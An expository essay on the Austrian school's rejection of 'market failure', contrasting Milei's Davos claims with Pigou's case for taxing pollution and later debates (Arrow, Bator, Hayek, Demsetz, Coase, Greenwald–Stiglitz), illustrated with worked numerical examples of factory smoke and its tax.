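# Austrian economists against the idea of market failure

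## Market failure and the Austrian school

Economists say a market fails when voluntary trade leaves possible gains unrealised, judged by a standard of efficiency. Pollution is the usual example. A factory whose smoke harms people who have no part in its trade produces more than it would if it had to pay for the damage. The English economist A. C. Pigou set out the argument early in the twentieth century, and most economists since have seen such cases as a reason for taxes or rules. Economists of the Austrian school, which began in Vienna in the 1870s and moved to Britain and the United States in the 1930s and 1940s, think this reasoning is faulty, and some of them hold that the phrase "market failure" has no meaning.

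Javier Milei, an economist who had become president of Argentina a few weeks earlier, brought that view to a much larger audience in January 2024, when he told the World Economic Forum's annual meeting that market failures do not exist. In *Davos 2024*, the Forum's transcript, Milei (2024) defined a market as a mechanism of cooperation in which people voluntarily exchange ownership rights. He argued that only coercion can spoil a voluntary exchange, and that the state is generally the only party able to coerce. He therefore called "market failure" an oxymoron and said that anyone who thinks they have found one should look for the state intervention behind it and, if they find none, look again. He attributed the error to neoclassical economics, the mainstream body of theory, whose practitioners, he said, blame the market when their model does not fit.

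Students, meanwhile, learn that markets can fail. OpenStax's *The Economics of Pollution*, a chapter of an introductory textbook, presents pollution as a standard case of market failure. In its example, makers who count only their own costs sell 45,000 refrigerators at $650 each, but each refrigerator also does $100 of harm through pollution. If the makers had to pay for that harm, the price would be $700 and sales would fall to 40,000. The textbook's figures imply that the last 5,000 refrigerators do $500,000 of harm but bring buyers and makers a combined gain of only $250,000, a net loss of $250,000.

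Milei did not mention pollution. He came closest when he complained about socialists who set humans against nature. The only supposed failure he discussed was monopoly, which he defended by arguing that increasing returns go with concentrated industries. The omission matters because his definition covers the people who buy and sell refrigerators but leaves out the person downwind of the factory, who exchanged nothing. An Austrian can answer that soot on somebody's house is a trespass, and therefore a kind of coercion. But the factory commits that trespass, so blaming the state requires the further claim that its courts failed to protect the householder.

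A claim of market failure raises three questions, which are whether the harm is real, whether the outcome can properly be called inefficient, and whether government should do something about it. People can agree on one and disagree on another. When soot from a refrigerator factory falls on its neighbours, hardly anybody disputes the harm. Austrian economists mostly object to the word "inefficient", because an economist who applies it to this case has to weigh the neighbours' losses against the buyers' gains and declare one sum larger. Someone who accepts that calculation may still expect officials to make things worse.

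Milei's own election produced an example of that last position. Shortly before the vote, 108 economists, including Thomas Piketty, published an open letter. *Milei's Message for Economists*, an article in the online economics library Econlib, reports that the letter complained that the laissez-faire model assumes markets work perfectly if left alone. Econlib's *Critics of Free Markets Strike Out* replied that no supporter of laissez-faire known to its author believes this, and that markets and governments both work imperfectly. That is a common defence of free markets, but at Davos Milei instead denied that markets are imperfect.

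### The standard of efficiency

A Pareto improvement, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, as each person judges it. For example, two children make a Pareto improvement when they swap sandwiches because each prefers the other's. Economists call a situation Pareto optimal when no such change is possible.

Very few public decisions pass so strict a test, so economists often use a looser one. A potential Pareto improvement, also called a Kaldor–Hicks improvement, is a change whose winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. An example from Ronald Coase, retold in Econlib's *Market Failures, Public Goods, and Externalities*, shows the difference. A rancher's extra steer brings in two dollars net and tramples three dollars' worth of a neighbouring farmer's crops. If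 the farmer pays the rancher $2.50 to give up the steer, each is fifty cents better off, and the deal is a Pareto improvement. If a judge orders the steer gone, the farmer gains three dollars and the rancher loses two. This is only a potential improvement because the farmer could compensate the rancher but doesn't, and someone has to decide that a dollar to the farmer counts for as much as a dollar to the rancher. The $250,000 in the refrigerator example is similar, since it adds up money across strangers and nobody compensates the customers who go without.

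Coase's bargain also depends on low transaction costs, which are the costs of finding trading partners, bargaining with them and enforcing the agreement. Two neighbours can reach an agreement in an afternoon. But if the same three dollars of damage is spread over three hundred gardens, each gardener loses only a cent, and none will even make a telephone call about it. The steer stays, although the benefit of removing it would still exceed the cost.

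Economists define market failure by comparison with an ideal market. Under perfect competition, there are so many well-informed buyers and sellers of an identical good that none of them can move the price. A wheat farmer who takes whatever the grain merchant is paying comes close. The lecture notes *Market Failure* give the central result, the first theorem of welfare economics, which states that the outcome of a competitive market is Pareto optimal. One of the theorem's conditions is the absence of unpriced harm, as an essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out. The essay also argues that the theory of such harms is shakier than people suppose. Milei's complaint about the model has a real target, because no one has ever seen the ideal market that real ones are compared with.

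An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who took no part in the decision and that no price reflects. OpenStax's example is an outdoor arena for country music half a mile from your porch, which is a negative externality if you hate the music and a series of free concerts if you love it. The textbook counts any effect on a third party as an externality, which is a little too broad. When a second bakery opens across the street, the first baker loses customers and is a third party to their purchases, but the harm reaches him only through the market. The University of Chicago's *Externalities Key Terms* classes such effects as "pecuniary" externalities, and economists do not ordinarily count them as failures, because the baker's former customers and his rival gain what he loses. Bryan Caplan's *Externalities* defines negative externalities more narrowly, as costs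 that it is infeasible to charge people for not imposing.

A public good is one that a person can use without using it up and that is hard to withhold from people who don't pay. Tyler Cowen's example in *Public Goods* is a fireworks show. It may be worth ten dollars to everyone in town, but people can watch from their back gardens, so each hopes the others will pay, and the show may never happen. Fireworks and smoke are similar enough that people often treat public goods and externalities as one subject. In *Two (Lay) Dogmas on Externalities*, the philosopher Vaughn Baltzly (2024) argues that this habit makes them too slow to look for negotiated solutions. A concert at the country-music arena is not a public good, because the promoter can fence the arena and sell tickets, but its noise is still an externality.

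### Who the Austrians are

The Austrian school dates from 1871, when Carl Menger published *Principles of Economics* in Vienna. According to Econlib's entry on the school, by Peter Boettke of George Mason University, "Austrian" began as an insult from German economists who thought that economics should study history and rejected Menger's universal laws. Menger's lasting contribution was a theory of value. Earlier economists had explained the value of a thing by what it cost to produce. Menger explained it by what one more unit was worth to the person choosing, so a second umbrella is worth less to someone than the first. Most economists now accept this. Austrians apply the same idea to cost, which they define as the value, to the person choosing, of the best alternative given up. Because that alternative never happens, the cost exists in the chooser's mind. If they are right, it may be impossible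 to observe the $100 of harm per refrigerator, and this is one of the main points in dispute.

Ludwig von Mises (1881–1973) gave the school its method. He held that economics starts from the fact that people use means to reach ends and proceeds by deduction, so statistics can illustrate its laws but never refute them. If two people trade an apple for a pear, each must, at that moment, prefer what they receive to what they give up. Both sides therefore expect to benefit from any voluntary exchange, and no survey is needed to show it. Mises liked to illustrate his method with Grand Central Station at rush hour, where an observer who recorded only moving bodies would never learn that people were going to work. He also originated the argument that socialist planners cannot calculate. Without private ownership, factories and materials are not traded and so have no prices, and without prices a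 planner cannot tell which uses of them are wasteful.

Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992), whom Mises mentored, shifted the emphasis from calculation to knowledge. The facts needed to direct an economy are scattered among millions of people, and often nobody could write them down. Prices help gather them. When tin becomes more expensive, its users economise without having to know whether a mine has closed or a new industry needs the metal. Hayek thought the limit applied to any planner, however able or well-meaning, because, as he wrote in *The Road to Serfdom*, no one can "be aware of the urgency of more than a limited number of needs."

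Israel Kirzner, a student of Mises, argued that markets approach the right prices through entrepreneurs, who notice gains from trade that everybody else has missed. Kirzner, whom Milei invoked by name at Davos, saw the market as a process of discovery that never ends. His theory offers an answer to the claim that markets are inefficient, since an unrealised gain is an opportunity for profit that somebody will eventually take. This is a good answer for a shop that charges too much but a weaker one for smoke, because by Caplan's definition nobody can feasibly charge for the gain, so an entrepreneur who cleaned the air would benefit the neighbours without being paid. In such cases the answer works only if someone also discovers a way of collecting payment, which does sometimes happen.

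Murray Rothbard (1926–1995), an American follower of Mises, took the deductive method furthest. He started from the premise that economists may speak only of preferences people show in actual choices, and argued that free exchange always raises social welfare and that no act of government can be shown to do so. He was an anarchist who wanted private firms to supply even police and courts.

### How they divide

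It is misleading, then, to speak of a single Austrian view of market failure. Caplan (1999), who came to reject the school's distinctive theories, describes its divisions in *The Austrian Search for Realistic Foundations*, a paper in the *Southern Economic Journal*. According to Caplan, Hayek disputed parts of mainstream economics but accepted its foundations, and late in life he went out of his way to praise its use of algebra. Mises and Rothbard rejected the mainstream theory of consumer choice and nearly all of mainstream welfare economics. Kirzner falls between them and Hayek. Even Mises and Rothbard differed on politics. Mises reviewed Rothbard's main treatise warmly and objected only to its philosophy of law.

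Hayek hardly disagreed with Pigou about pollution. In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek (1944) argued that the price system works when owners reap the benefits of their property and bear the damage it does to others, and that in some fields no legal arrangement can bring this about. For deforestation, some methods of farming, and the smoke and noise of factories, he wrote, "we must find some substitute for the regulation by the price mechanism." He thought a ban on certain poisons was compatible with competition if it bound all producers equally and was not a disguised control of prices or quantities. He said the only question was whether the advantages outweighed the social costs. This is consistent with his argument about knowledge, because he wanted the state to set general rules and leave the particulars to the people who know them, and a rule about poisons can be general.

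Other Austrians regard this as a surrender. Walter Block's 1996 article *Hayek's Road to Serfdom* quotes the passage and objects that it would justify practically anything. Block argues that flower boxes, soap and smiling at strangers also benefit people who do not pay, so a government entitled to correct externalities could subsidise baths. He adds that one person's benefit is another's harm. A pacifist may count national defence as an injury, and no economist can weigh the pacifist's distress against the patriot's comfort. The first objection is weaker, because Hayek called for action only where the gap between private and social reckoning "becomes important", which excludes benefits as small as those of flower boxes. The second is harder to dismiss, because deciding which gaps are important requires comparing them.

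Rothbard was angrier, and he objected to Hayek's definition of coercion. In January 1958 he reported on the manuscript of Hayek's *The Constitution of Liberty* to the Volker Fund, which had helped to pay for it. In the report, published much later as Mises Daily's *Confidential Memo on Hayek's "Constitution of Liberty"* (1958), he calls the book "evil" and predicts that opponents will forever be able to say "even Hayek admits". Rothbard defined coercion as physical violence or the threat of it. On his reading, Hayek did not count a law as coercive if it was general and predictable. A pollution rule that applied to every factory would pass Hayek's test but fail Rothbard's, because police would enforce it with the threat of force.

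Milei's language at Davos was closer to Rothbard's, contrasting voluntary exchange with state violence. His conclusion was milder, since he listed "limited government" among the essentials for growth, a concession Rothbard never made. *Palabras del Presidente de la Nación Javier Milei* (Milei 2026), his speech at Davos two years later, repeats a claim by Jesús Huerta de Soto, a Spanish economist of the Austrian school, that efficiency is compatible with only one scheme of justice, the one that respects private property. This moves the argument from what markets achieve to property rights, which householders living near a polluting factory also have.

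## The Pigouvian argument for taxing harm

Arthur Cecil Pigou (1877–1959), who taught economics at Cambridge, asked whether people who follow their own interest will put a country's resources to their most productive uses. He wrote in *The Economics of Welfare* (first published 1920) that an industrialist is generally interested only in the private net product of an investment, meaning what it yields to the person who makes it. The social net product is what the investment yields to everybody, including the benefits and injuries to other people. When the two differ, self-interest does not lead people to put resources to their most productive uses.

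Suppose investors can put their money into a cotton mill or a bakery. They move it to whichever pays better, and returns in a trade fall as money flows in, so they stop when the last $100 earns the same in both, say $10. If the mill's smoke costs its neighbours $6 in laundry and paint, the last $100 in the mill adds only $4 to what the country produces. Moving it to the bakery would add another $6, but investors have no reason to do so because they earn $10 either way. Pigou measured success by the "national dividend", roughly what economists now call national income. In *The Economics of Welfare*, he argued that, leaving aside the costs of moving resources, the dividend is largest when the marginal social net product is the same in every use. Here it is $4 in the mill and $10 in the bakery. Investors equalise the marginal private net product instead, at $10 in both, and so they put too much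 money into the smoky trade.

Pigou took his examples from the England around him. Smoke in large towns damaged buildings and vegetables and made people spend more on washing and artificial light. Rabbits from one landowner's game preserve overran a neighbour's fields. Pigou left out losses caused only by changes in prices, such as those of a gas company whose customers switch to electric light. Some of his other examples are easier to dispute. His "crowning illustration" was factory work by women shortly before and after childbirth, which he thought injured their children, and he also included loans to foreign governments that then went to war. An economist has to decide which of these count as harm to others before calculating a tax.

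When a tenant farmer neglects land that will go back to the landlord, the two can write compensation into the lease. Pigou thought mill smoke was different because the people it harms are not parties to the contract between the mill and its customers. Ronald Coase objected in 1960 that they might make their own contract with the mill. Pigou wrote that the state could remove the divergence between private and social returns by encouraging or restraining investment, most obviously through "bounties and taxes". He pointed to the special taxes on drink in nearly all countries, and to the British petrol duty, which paid for roads.

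### A factory in numbers

Economists now state the argument in terms of costs. In a simple example, many small factories in a town make the same product. Demand is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price in dollars and Q is the number of units sold, so the most eager buyer would pay almost $100 and the buyer of the eightieth unit would pay $20. Each unit costs $20 to make, including an ordinary return to the owner, and the smoke from making it does $30 of harm to the neighbours.

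Competition pushes the price down to $20, and the factories sell 80 units. For an owner deciding whether to make one more, the cost and the price are both $20. The neighbours pay the $30 in laundry bills, so the owner doesn't count it. Someone who did would put the cost of a unit at $50 and stop when the next buyer valued the product at less than that. Setting 100 − Q equal to 50 gives an output of 50 units.

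The units between 50 and 80 cost more than they are worth. The sixtieth, for example, is worth $40 to its buyer but costs $20 to make and does $30 of harm, a loss of $10. The loss grows steadily from zero at the fiftieth unit to $30 at the eightieth, so the total is the area of a triangle 30 units wide and $30 high, or ½ × 30 × 30 = $450.

A tax of $30 a unit, equal to the marginal external cost, raises the factories' cost to $50. The price rises with it, buyers who value the product at less than $50 stop buying, and sales fall to 50 units. The tax is attractive because the tax office needs little information to set it. The office does not have to find out who values the product most or tell any factory how much to make, but it does have to estimate the $30 external cost correctly to set the right tax.

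| | No tax | Tax of $30 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 80 | 50 | −30 |
| Buyers' gain (what the goods are worth to them, less the price) | $3,200 | $1,250 | −$1,950 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | $1,500 | +$1,500 |
| Harm to neighbours | −$2,400 | −$1,500 | +$900 |
| Total | $800 | $1,250 | +$450 |

The buyers lose $1,950, the treasury collects $1,500, and the neighbours suffer $900 less harm, so the $450 is a net gain that no single group receives. If the treasury gave its $1,500 to the buyers and the neighbours paid them another $450, the buyers would be fully compensated and the neighbours would still be $450 better off. The tax is therefore a potential Pareto improvement, because the winners could compensate every loser and still come out ahead. Neighbours still suffer $1,500 of harm at the efficient output. A ban on the product would spare them all of it, but it would also destroy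 the buyers' gain and leave a total of zero, which is worse than the $800 the untaxed market produces.

In practice nobody arranges the compensation, so anyone who calls the town better off is assuming that a dollar is worth the same to everybody. Many people would reject that assumption if the buyers were poor and the neighbours rich. Pigou did not think that equal sums brought equal satisfaction. In *Pigou's "Prima Facie Case"* (2006), the historian of economics Steven Medema quotes a 1935 lecture in which Pigou said that "the ninth course of the plutocrat's dinner" gives much less satisfaction than the milk it might have bought for a poor man's child. By that reasoning, how much satisfaction the $450 represents depends on who gains and who loses.

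The calculation also assumes that the demand curve correctly measures what the product is worth to buyers, that the $30 correctly measures what the smoke costs the neighbours, and that firms compete. A single firm facing the same demand would make 40 units, already fewer than the efficient 50, and charge $60. The $30 tax would cut its output to 25 units and reduce the town's total from $1,200 to about $940.

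Finally, the example assumes that smoke can be reduced only by making less of the product. Suppose that a filter costing $10 a unit would stop the smoke. The product would then cost $30, the factories would sell 70 units, and the total would be $2,450, nearly twice what the tax achieves without filters. Owners would have a reason to buy filters if the tax were on smoke, because a $10 filter would save them $30 in tax, but not if the tax were on each unit sold. Pigou himself listed smoke prevention among services that go unrewarded, since an owner who pays for it benefits neighbours who pay nothing.

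### When a market is efficient

Many economists after Pigou wanted to judge markets without comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. Hla Myint wrote in 1948 that Pigou's approach was more realistic but that such comparisons made it "unacceptable to the purist economist" (quoted in *"Exceptional and Unimportant"?*, Medema's 2020 history of the idea of externalities). The purists used Pareto's standard, which requires no such comparisons, and asked when a market would meet it.

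*The Organization of Economic Activity* (Arrow 1969) gives a version of the first welfare theorem in which a competitive equilibrium is Pareto-efficient if markets are universal. A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices at which people buy what they most want among the things they can afford, firms maximize profit, and supply equals demand. The prices must be the same for everyone, known to everyone, and beyond anyone's control, and charging them must cost nothing. Markets are universal when each person's well-being depends only on what that person buys, and no firm's choices affect what another firm can produce.

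The proof is short if people only trade goods that already exist. Suppose that a different distribution of the goods would make Ann better off and nobody worse off. Ann's new basket must cost more than she could spend, because otherwise she would have bought it. Everybody else's new basket must cost at least as much as their old one, because otherwise they could have bought something just as good and had money left to buy more. So the new baskets together must cost more than the old ones. But they contain the same goods at the same prices, so no such distribution is possible.

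The argument involves adding up money across people, but only as bookkeeping, without comparing one person's happiness with another's. It fails at the first step in the case of smoke, because a householder may want cleaner air and be able to afford it, but not have bought any because nobody was selling it.

Arrow described an externality as a missing market. If the effect of a factory's smoke on each household were a separate commodity with its own price, the first welfare theorem would apply again. He gave two reasons why such markets seldom exist. A seller of clean air cannot supply it to one household and withhold it from the next. Even if the seller could, each household's air would have only one buyer, so competition would not set the price.

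Other markets are missing too. Arrow noted that people cannot make most of their future purchases in today's markets, and that an insurer who can't tell healthy customers from sick ones cannot offer each the right policy. Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz later made the insurance argument much more general. Arrow also thought it better to speak of transaction costs than of failure, since every way of allocating resources has them, including government. If officials make the decisions instead of a market, for instance, they may need elaborate studies to find out what people want.

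A second theorem concerns fairness. If markets are universal and no economies of scale are so large that one firm could serve the whole market more cheaply than several, competition can produce any Pareto-efficient outcome, provided that someone first redistributes what people own. Complaints about the market then reduce to complaints about the distribution of income. An economy in which one family owns nearly everything can be Pareto-efficient, and Arrow repeated Pareto's warning that none of this is a reason to accept what the market produces if the distribution is unacceptable.

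### From broken conditions to kinds of failure

Francis Bator, an economist at MIT, brought the phrase "market failure" into economics in 1958. Marciano and Medema (2015), in *Market Failure in Context*, quote his definition of it as the failure of "a more or less idealized system of price-market institutions" to keep desirable activities going or to stop undesirable ones. Bator (1958), in *The Anatomy of Market Failure*, describes five ways prices can fail. There may be no prices that would lead people to the best outcome. Prices may lead firms to a level of output that is better than nearby levels but worse than one further away. They may leave a useful industry running at a loss. There may be too little competition, or the law may stop anyone from charging the right price. Bator traced all five to three causes, which he called kinds of externality.

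"Ownership externalities" arise when nobody can charge for a resource, such as a fishery or the air that absorbs smoke. Frank Knight, an American economist, had made a similar point against Pigou in 1924. Pigou had imagined two free roads between the same places, one good but narrow and the other broad but bad. Drivers crowd on to the good road until it is no quicker than the bad one, so its quality is wasted. A tax would send some of them to the bad road, where they would be no worse off, and speed up the rest. Knight agreed, but replied that a private owner of the good road would charge a toll with the same effect. Pigou had already dropped the example from his book.

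"Technical externalities" come from large economies of scale. Once a bridge is built, another crossing costs almost nothing, so the efficient toll is close to zero, too low for the owner to recover the cost of building it. Any higher toll turns away people who would have gained by crossing. Private ownership does not solve this problem, and Bator thought these cases "much more important" than the first kind.

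For the third kind, "public good externalities", Bator drew on Paul Samuelson's 1954 article, whose main result concerns how much of a shared good to supply. A buyer of bread compares the price of another loaf with what it is worth to that buyer alone. For a shared good, the sum of what everybody would pay for a little more has to be compared with its cost. A street lamp that costs $12 a month and is worth $5 to each of three neighbours is worth having, since together they value it at $15, but none of them would buy it alone. If a collector promises to charge each of them whatever they say the lamp is worth, each does better to name a low figure. *Paul Samuelson* (2017), a blog post about the article, quotes his conclusion that "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals". Samuelson held that no decentralised price system could find the right amount of such a good.

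The $30 of harm per unit from the factory's smoke is likewise the total harm to everyone who breathes it, and neighbours who expect a tax to cost them nothing have a reason to exaggerate their share.

Economists eventually kept the word "externality" for Bator's first kind and treated the other two as separate market failures. Bator's subject was narrower than his vocabulary suggests because, as Medema points out, he set out to study an ideal system of prices and expressly left aside the efficiency of "real life" market institutions. Pigou had written about soot in towns, but by 1958 his subject had become a list of the ways a model's conditions can fail to hold. Milei complains that economists blame the market when their model does not fit, and this criticism is more plausible against Bator than against Pigou.

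### What Pigou thought of governments

Pigou's case for intervention was more cautious than his followers and critics came to believe when they read him as recommending it wherever private and social costs diverge. When self-interest sends the wrong amount of resources into an industry, he wrote, there is "a prima facie case for public intervention", but it remains only a prima facie case until someone has considered whether the government is fit to intervene. It was not enough to compare actual markets with "the best adjustment that economists in their studies can imagine", because public authorities were prone to ignorance, pressure from organised groups and corruption. He described companies that kept up a permanent lobby and supplied politicians with campaign funds. He had made the same points in a 1912 book, and a writer for the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), a free-market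 body, therefore counts him among the founders of public choice, the school that studies politicians and officials as self-interested people.

According to Medema, Pigou said in his 1935 lecture that governments' ability to correct a failure depends on the place, the time and the kind of failure, and that each case has to be judged on its details. He expected lobbying to make state action more useful to the strong than to the weak people who needed it. He also doubted that public servants would forecast demand better than private firms.

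But Pigou thought modern governments were fit for some interventions that earlier ones would have bungled. He believed that British officials had become far more honest and capable over the previous century, and he put his hopes in expert commissions whose members would serve long terms and so escape most electoral pressure. He wanted councils to plan towns, because "no 'invisible hand'" would produce a well-arranged town from the separate decisions of speculators. His doubts about government fill only a few pages of a very long book, so it is understandable that some readers remembered the taxes and forgot the doubts.

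For decades, few economists took up Pigou's proposed taxes. Medema found that economists hardly discussed smoke and similar harms for more than thirty years after 1920, and that those who built the formal theory usually mentioned them only to assume them away. Tibor Scitovsky reported in 1954 that some of his colleagues thought such effects "exceptional and unimportant". Detailed proposals to charge polluters came in the 1960s from specialists in natural resources, above all Allen Kneese, who called them "effluent charges". *A History of Pricing Pollution* (Banzhaf 2020) shows that these specialists rarely cited Pigou on the subject and drew more on American work about land and shared resources. The label "Pigouvian" came into wide use only in the 1970s.

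Pigou rejected blind trust in government in his published work, so critics who accuse him of it are wrong. The Austrian objection to adding up different people's gains and losses does apply to him, because he had to do this to compare a mill's profit with its neighbours' laundry bills.

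## Whether market failure is only a mismatch between model and world

Twelve years before Bator compared markets with an ideal system of prices, Hayek attacked that ideal. In *The Meaning of Competition*, a 1946 lecture, he argued that the economists' model of perfect competition is in important respects the opposite of what other people mean by the word. He took his definition from Samuel Johnson, for whom competing meant trying to gain what someone else is trying to gain at the same time. Sellers compete when they advertise, undercut one another or improve their goods. In the model they can do none of these things, because they all sell an identical product at the same price to fully informed buyers. Hayek concluded that "'perfect' competition means indeed the absence of all competitive activities" (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2014).

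The small factories that sell at $20 show what he meant. Competition pushed the price down to $20, so at some point one owner charged $25, a rival tried $23, and customers switched. The model applies only after this is over, when an owner who charged less would lose money on every unit and one who charged more would sell nothing. It describes where rivalry might end and leaves out how the owners get there, including how they found out that they could make the product for $20.

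This is a strong objection to economists who treat advertising, distinctive products or temporary high profits as defects because the model excludes them. It has less force against Pigou's argument about smoke, because the neighbours' laundry bills are the same whether the factories are still competing for customers or have settled at $20.

### Comparing a market with an ideal

Harold Demsetz, an American economist outside the Austrian school, made a more general complaint in 1969. He wrote that much of the economics of public policy compares an existing, imperfect arrangement with an ideal one, although the real choice is between imperfect arrangements. He called this comparison the "nirvana approach", in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021). According to Econlib's *Harold Demsetz*, he accused Kenneth Arrow of taking this approach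 when Arrow argued that free enterprise would spend too little on invention.

Demsetz thought the approach encouraged three fallacies, which the Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) lists as "the grass is always greener", "the free lunch" and "people could be different". An economist could easily commit all three when analysing factory smoke. An economist who concludes that the government will do better because the factories make too much smoke, without examining the government, commits the grass-is-greener fallacy. One who counts the $450 that the ideal tax would gain, but not the inspectors' wages, commits the free-lunch fallacy. One who complains that the neighbours exaggerate their losses is wishing that people were different.

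Demsetz's argument requires economists to name an alternative that could exist and to count its costs, which Pigou had also said they should do. It doesn't show that the smoke is harmless or that a tax would fail. The same requirement applies to people who prefer markets, since courts that enforce every property right perfectly are also an ideal. Demsetz did not always meet it himself. *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis* (Cole 2013) calls Demsetz's well-known 1967 article on the origins of private property a perfect example of the nirvana approach, because it claimed to compare institutions but analysed only one.

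### What the word "externality" adds

Arrow attributed smoke to a missing market for clean air. Carl Dahlman pointed out in 1979 that such a market may be missing because it would cost too much to run. If bargaining would cost the factory and its neighbours more than they could gain from it, they are right not to bargain. Anyone who still calls the result a failure is assuming that somebody else, usually the government, could deal with the smoke more cheaply. Dahlman therefore described the concept of an externality as "a normative judgment about the role of government".

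Zerbe and McCurdy (1999), in *The Failure of Market Failure*, quote that phrase and illustrate the argument with numbers. Suppose a firm's pollution does $125,000 of damage to a neighbour, and a device costing $100,000 would stop it. The neighbour would gain $25,000 by paying for the device, so the two should reach an agreement as long as lawyers and negotiations cost less than that. If the pollution continues, an observer can infer that an agreement would cost at least $25,000. This assumes that both have noticed the possible bargain, which Israel Kirzner would question. A government could order the firm to install the device, but if the order also made the firm keep records at a cost of $26,000, it would do $1,000 more harm than good. The pollution is the same whatever the records cost, so whether the order is worth giving depends only on the cost of the remedy.

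Zerbe and McCurdy also complain that market failures, as defined in textbooks, are everywhere. A neighbour who plants too few flowers causes one, if more flowers would add more to the value of the other houses than they cost. So does a driver who holds up the cars behind. Yet American officials were relying on the concept to decide when to regulate. Guidelines under a 1993 executive order required them to establish whether a problem was a "significant market failure", and in 1994 they defended stricter wind-resistance standards for trailer homes partly by citing externalities. Zerbe and McCurdy compare the theory to the old belief in bodily humours, which doctors used to justify bleeding their patients.

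The economist Gerald Faulhaber had already answered a similar complaint in 1987. He imagined a physicist who gives up on Newton's laws, saying "Yes, but friction is ubiquitous!" Engineers make a good living by dealing with friction, he wrote, and the important question is how serious a market failure is. Zerbe and McCurdy reply that the economic counterpart of friction is transaction costs, and that analysts who ignore them will go wrong everywhere.

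By this point the two sides recommend much the same thing. Zerbe and McCurdy want governments to intervene wherever the benefits exceed the costs by the Kaldor–Hicks test, and they accept that a government's power to compel may make it the cheapest supplier of clean air. They have dropped the word "failure" but still make the same calculation, so an Austrian who objects to adding the neighbours' losses to the buyers' gains has to object to their approach as much as to Pigou's.

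Their best evidence comes from cases in which economists deduced a failure without checking. In 1952 the British economist James Meade argued that beekeepers and apple growers benefit each other without payment, and that only taxes and subsidies could correct this. Steven Cheung investigated in Washington State and reported in 1973 that farmers and beekeepers routinely made contracts, some on postcards. The contracts specified the number of hives, the fee and the protection of the bees from pesticide. Economists had also expected sharecroppers to neglect their land, because the landlord takes part of every extra bushel. Cheung found that tenant farms in China and Taiwan before the land reforms of 1949 yielded no less than other farms, and that the written leases specified which improvements to make.

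So nobody should infer a market failure from a model alone. But these cases are weaker evidence about factory smoke, because it may affect a thousand households, and they can't settle a dispute as easily as a beekeeper and a farmer can with a handshake. Zerbe and McCurdy themselves stress how easily the two can agree when they explain why the contracts work.

People can study the smoke and its effects without assuming perfect competition or using the term "externality". A chemist can measure the soot in the air, a doctor can compare the town's coughs with those of a cleaner town, and an engineer can test whether a filter works. To call the smoke inefficient, an economist must also choose an alternative that could exist and a rule for weighing gains to some people against losses to others.

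Critics who call market failure a construct are therefore right about the classification, but the cough is real. The classification is still useful. "Trespass" and "bankruptcy" are also classifications, and courts use them to decide cases.

### Milei on increasing returns

Javier Milei started from a different part of the theory when he made the argument in May 2024 at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. He said that economists whose model doesn't fit the world should discard the model, adding, "You don't get angry with reality." He thinks economists have made this mistake for a century with increasing returns, which occur when a firm's output grows faster than the resources it uses. His example is Adam Smith's pin factory, where workers who divide the job into many small steps each make thousands of pins a day, while one working alone could make perhaps twenty.

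Increasing returns violate the conditions economists use to prove that a competitive equilibrium exists. Suppose a pin machine costs $1,000 a day to run and each box of pins costs another $1. If the firm has to accept a market price of $1 a box, it loses $1,000 however many boxes it makes, so it produces none. If the price is $1.01, it earns a cent on each box, covers the cost of the machine after 100,000 boxes, and always gains by making more. No price leads such a firm to choose a definite positive output. In practice, one or a few large firms take over the market and charge more than $1, and some people who would have paid $1.05 go without pins. Textbooks call this a market failure.

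Milei (2026), in *Address to the World Economic Forum*, says that since 1800 income per head has grown fifteenfold and the population tenfold, while extreme poverty has fallen from 95% to 10%. He attributes this to increasing returns. He argues that if regulators make large firms behave like perfectly competitive ones, they remove the profits that pay for new machines and so end growth. He had earlier objected at Hoover to Ramsey pricing, which lets a regulated firm recover its costs, because it still removes the extra profit that rewards innovation.

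Milei is right that violating the first welfare theorem's conditions does not prove that a market has failed, because the theorem implies nothing about markets that don't meet them. He is also right that people who go without a box of pins this year because of a high price may be better off in ten years if the profit pays for a better machine. Many mainstream economists agree, and governments grant patents for the same reason.

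The historical record, however, lets us compare the modern world only with the world of 1800, not with a modern world under different rules, so it cannot show that increasing returns need no correction. The growth theorist Paul Romer, who also built his work on increasing returns, concluded in 1990 that markets produce too little growth because inventors cannot collect the full value of what they discover, and so too little effort goes into research.

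The argument also has little bearing on smoke pollution. The factories in the town are small, and each unit costs $20 however many they make, so they meet the condition that the pin factory violates. Their smoke still does $30 of harm per unit. At Hoover, Milei called the textbook case of a firm polluting the water a problem of defining property. That differs from the argument about models because it concerns the cause of a real problem, not whether one exists.

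### Measuring markets against what is feasible

Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz met much of Demsetz's challenge in 1986, in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, which does not compare markets with an ideal in which everybody knows everything. In their models, firms and insurers lack information about the people they deal with, and some markets are missing. The government knows no more than anybody else, cannot supply the missing markets, and can only tax and subsidise things that people buy. They found that such a government could still, in general, make everyone better off.

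Fire insurance shows how this works. Suppose that a town's households are alike, that each smokes 100 packs of cigarettes a year at $5 a pack, and that each pack adds $1 on average to the fire damage that insurers pay for. The insurers cannot watch their customers smoke, so everyone pays the same premium, and a household that smokes less saves almost nothing on insurance. Now the government, which does not know who smokes in bed, taxes cigarettes at ten cents a pack and returns the money in equal shares. Each household cuts back to 98 packs. The two packs it gives up were worth between $5.00 and $5.10 each to it, so it loses only about ten cents by going without them. But claims fall by $2 per household, and so do premiums, which leaves each household about $1.90 better off.

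Economists usually ignore effects that reach people only through prices, such as a second bakery's effect on the first, because the gains and losses cancel out. Greenwald and Stiglitz showed that these gains and losses no longer cancel out when information is imperfect. For example, each household's smoking raises everyone else's insurance premium, and nobody gains a matching amount.

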